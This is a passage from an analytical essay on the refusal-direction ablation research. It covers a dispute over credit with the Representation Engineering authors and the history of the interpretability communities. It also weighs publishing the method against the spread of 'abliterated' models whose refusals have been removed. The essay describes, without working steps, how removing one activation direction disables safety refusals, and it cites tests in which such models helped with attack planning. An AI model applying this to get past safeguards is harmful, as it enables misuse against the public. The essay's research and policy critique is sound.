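Zou's point about projection is mathematically correct. Directional ablation can be written as an addition:

x′ = x + c r̂, with c = −(r̂ · x)

But the coefficient c depends on the activation, whereas subtracting a fixed vector removes the same amount everywhere. The two operations can therefore have quite different side effects, and side effects were central to the post's claims.

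Causing refusals and stopping them are also separate tests, so section 6.2 doesn't show the post's main result. The notebook is a closer precedent because it stopped a refusal, but one prompt on one model can't establish a general result.

The complaint about the missing citation was justified, and the authors accepted it. The earlier paper, *Representation Engineering*, had supplied much of the approach and a good part of the evidence that a direction can cause refusals, but the claim that it had shown "exactly this" was too strong.

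### Is a forum post a draft or a publication?

Hendrycks was willing to treat the forum as a place for rough drafts, where a missing citation matters little. But his strongest argument was that researchers who tell readers how to cite their post are asking for academic credit, and so owe the same credit to others. Otherwise, they would have an incentive to post notes every day to claim ideas first, pressuring everyone else to do the same.

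Panickssery agreed that the paper should cite *Representation Engineering*, but thought people should be free to post research updates without a full literature review. Many posts and papers on steering had appeared around the same time. Requiring a complete survey would delay or discourage early reports.

Researchers also use forum posts to establish who did something first, so calling the posts drafts doesn't remove the problem. Panickssery's claim to priority relied on a forum post, and Zou's closest precedent was a notebook whose result the paper did not report. If only papers counted, neither the post nor the notebook would deserve a mention. It seems more sensible to base the duty to credit on what the author knows than on the format. An informal post doesn't need to survey the field, but its authors can name the closest earlier work they know of and explain the difference in a few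 sentences.

The forum's voting system made the discussion harder. Hendrycks complained that his comment had quickly fallen to −18, which he called retaliation by people ganging up. Panickssery replied that she had voted to express strong disagreement and was not part of the team. A low score doesn't show whether voters disagreed with the accusation, disliked its tone or were loyal to the authors. Hendrycks also wrote that he often got this reaction when he brought up academic standards on LessWrong, perhaps because they seemed like rules imposed by an outside community.

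### Two communities studying the same models

The history of the field helps explain that remark. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two communities that came to study language models separately. By 2016, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were publishing analyses of what neural networks learn about language, and they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018. The other community began in computer vision. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a model's output. His work moved to language models in 2021, and it often attracted people from outside NLP, or outside machine learning altogether, who were worried about catastrophic risks from AI.

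Until mid-2023, this second group shared most of its research on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Many NLP researchers didn't know it existed. Newcomers to mechanistic interpretability often learned from guides whose reading lists on language models began with work from 2021 or 2022. When the groups met at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing known methods.

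Several methods used to study refusal have roots in earlier research. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that Nanda's guide to the field attributed activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. They trace steering vectors to earlier work in which researchers added and subtracted word vectors. Sparse encoding, the idea behind sparse autoencoders, was also an established topic in NLP.

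*Representation Engineering* drew the same complaint that its authors later made. In 2023, Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, welcomed the paper as important work but objected that it failed to engage with about five years of research on the same topics. His objection doesn't weaken the case for citing the paper in April 2024, but it suggests that missing citations were a common problem in a fast-growing field. The problem wasn't limited to one team or to forums, since *Representation Engineering* was a paper with a literature review.

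Researchers still disagree about what counts as new. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, presents the mechanistic side's view that detailed accounts of mechanisms provide deeper insight than earlier methods did. The refusal research offers some support for this, since interventions answered questions that classifiers could not. However, Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that many early NLP studies also checked their findings with causal interventions, so the use of interventions doesn't clearly separate the two communities.

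There have been several attempts to bring them together. The BlackboxNLP organisers invited mechanistic researchers to a panel in 2023, where Nanda conceded that his community had made little effort to publish in specialised NLP venues. One obstacle was the main NLP association's policy on preprints, which it has since relaxed. In November 2026, Saphra and researchers from both traditions published *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety. They included Hassan Sajjad and Yanai Elazar, whose earlier NLP research Saphra and Wiegreffe had cited as precedents. The survey is good evidence of collaboration, but not of whether researchers now read more widely before they post a result.

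*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for researchers to develop shared guidelines by continuously reviewing one another's work. Commenters on LessWrong already do some of this informally. Under the April post, one reader reported that a steered version of Llama 3 8B predicted ordinary text slightly better than the original, with a perplexity of 9.22 against 9.75. But the reader had compressed the original model more heavily than the steered one, and another reader warned that Llama 3 8B is especially sensitive to compression. The exchange quickly caught a real flaw, but it depended on someone with the right knowledge happening to read the thread.

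### What changed between the post and the paper

Arditi and colleagues released the first version of the full paper on 17 June 2024 and revised it on 15 July. They presented the work at a workshop on mechanistic interpretability at ICML 2024, a machine learning conference. NeurIPS then accepted it for its main conference track.

| | April post | Conference paper |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of other abilities | None | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K, TruthfulQA and measures of text prediction |
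| Limits stated | A better method may exist; the direction's meaning is unknown; later models may differ | Also warns about proprietary models, rules of thumb in selection and flawed measures of coherence |
| Related work | Missing at first, added on 28 April | A full section |
| Text that stops a model refusing | Early, unreported investigations | An analysis of how such text weakens the refusal signal |

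The ability tests made the largest difference to the argument, because they revealed a drop in performance on TruthfulQA that readers of the post could not see. The added limitations also matter, because readers can use them to judge how far to trust the claim that side effects were small.

It isn't clear that peer review led to such improvements. The team thanks the anonymous reviewers in the paper, but the acknowledgement doesn't show which changes they prompted, if any. The team had planned the ability tests in April and included them in the June version. They had also promised a related-work section for the paper before anyone reviewed it. The only change with a documented outside cause is the section they added to the post in response to a public argument in the comments.

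### The case for publishing

Both versions describe an intervention that can stop a chat model refusing, so the team had to decide whether to publish something that people could misuse. Some AI safety researchers had already argued that interpretability research should not be published at all because it might speed up dangerous AI capabilities. The concern here was more direct, because anyone who downloads an open model can alter it.

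*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* argued that its publication introduced no new risk. Other researchers had already shown that a little further training on harmful examples could undo a model's safety training. Developers had also released base versions, without safety training, of all the models in the study.

They also expected publication to help. The result gave other researchers evidence of how fragile safety training was, which could inform decisions about releasing the weights of more powerful models, and they hoped it would lead to sturdier training methods. If refusal can be removed this easily, developers who don't know that may rely on a safeguard that will not last.

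### The case against

The weakest part of this argument is the step from "already possible" to "no new risk". The authors described their method as simpler and cheaper than earlier ones, and a method that needs less money and skill can increase misuse even if it makes nothing new possible. Base models are also a poor substitute for an altered chat model, because they don't reliably follow instructions and, as Kissane and colleagues later found, often refuse harmful requests.

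This argument is also in tension with the one about credit. The authors defended their originality by stressing that their intervention worked consistently and kept the model coherent, and Panickssery listed the same advantage first. Those properties make a causal experiment more convincing, but they also make an altered model more useful to someone with bad intentions. If Zou was right that the earlier paper had already shown the result, the post added less to both science and the risk.

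Altered models have since become common. Their makers call the technique abliteration. The hosting site Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models described this way in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Free tools let people without specialist training use the technique. In April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of such models, and one member said afterwards that he found their availability frightening.

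These counts don't show how much of the growth is due to the April post. Open models also grew in number and capability over the same period, and at least two other groups had been working on similar interventions. The counts also don't show what people do with the models, which run on private computers where developers can't monitor them. WXXI News also describes legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and simulations of terrorist attacks for law enforcement. The developer of one tool objects to a few large companies deciding what everyone else may ask, and argues that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power.

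There is little evidence of actual harm so far. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism tested more than 130 models on requests that someone planning an attack might make. Every model whose refusals had been removed in this way failed. But the test measures whether a model supplies what the user asked for, not whether a person could act on it. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the organisation found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models. WXXI News mentions a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives. This is weak evidence, though groups that use such models have good reason to hide it.

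The assessment was based on the chat models of early 2024, but people can also apply a published method to later, more capable models. *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents* (2026), a December study, found that the risk extends to models acting as agents.

Some of the hoped-for research on sturdier safeguards has begun to appear. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) proposes a defence that developers can add after training, and *INSEP* (2026) proposes one that makes the refusal direction harder to separate from the rest of the model. Both appeared more than two years after the post, and neither can protect copies of older models that people have already downloaded. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data. This doesn't depend on refusal, because a model can't easily provide information it never learned.

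Publishing was defensible given what the team knew in April 2024, but "no new risk" was an overstatement. The team discussed whether to publish but didn't discuss publishing less. A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights mainly needs to know that others can remove its refusals cheaply, which the team could have reported without a public demonstration. Withholding the demonstration would probably have gained little time, since the method is simple enough to rebuild from a description. Withholding the description as well would have prevented other researchers from checking the claim or discovering, as several later did, that one direction is only part of how models refuse.
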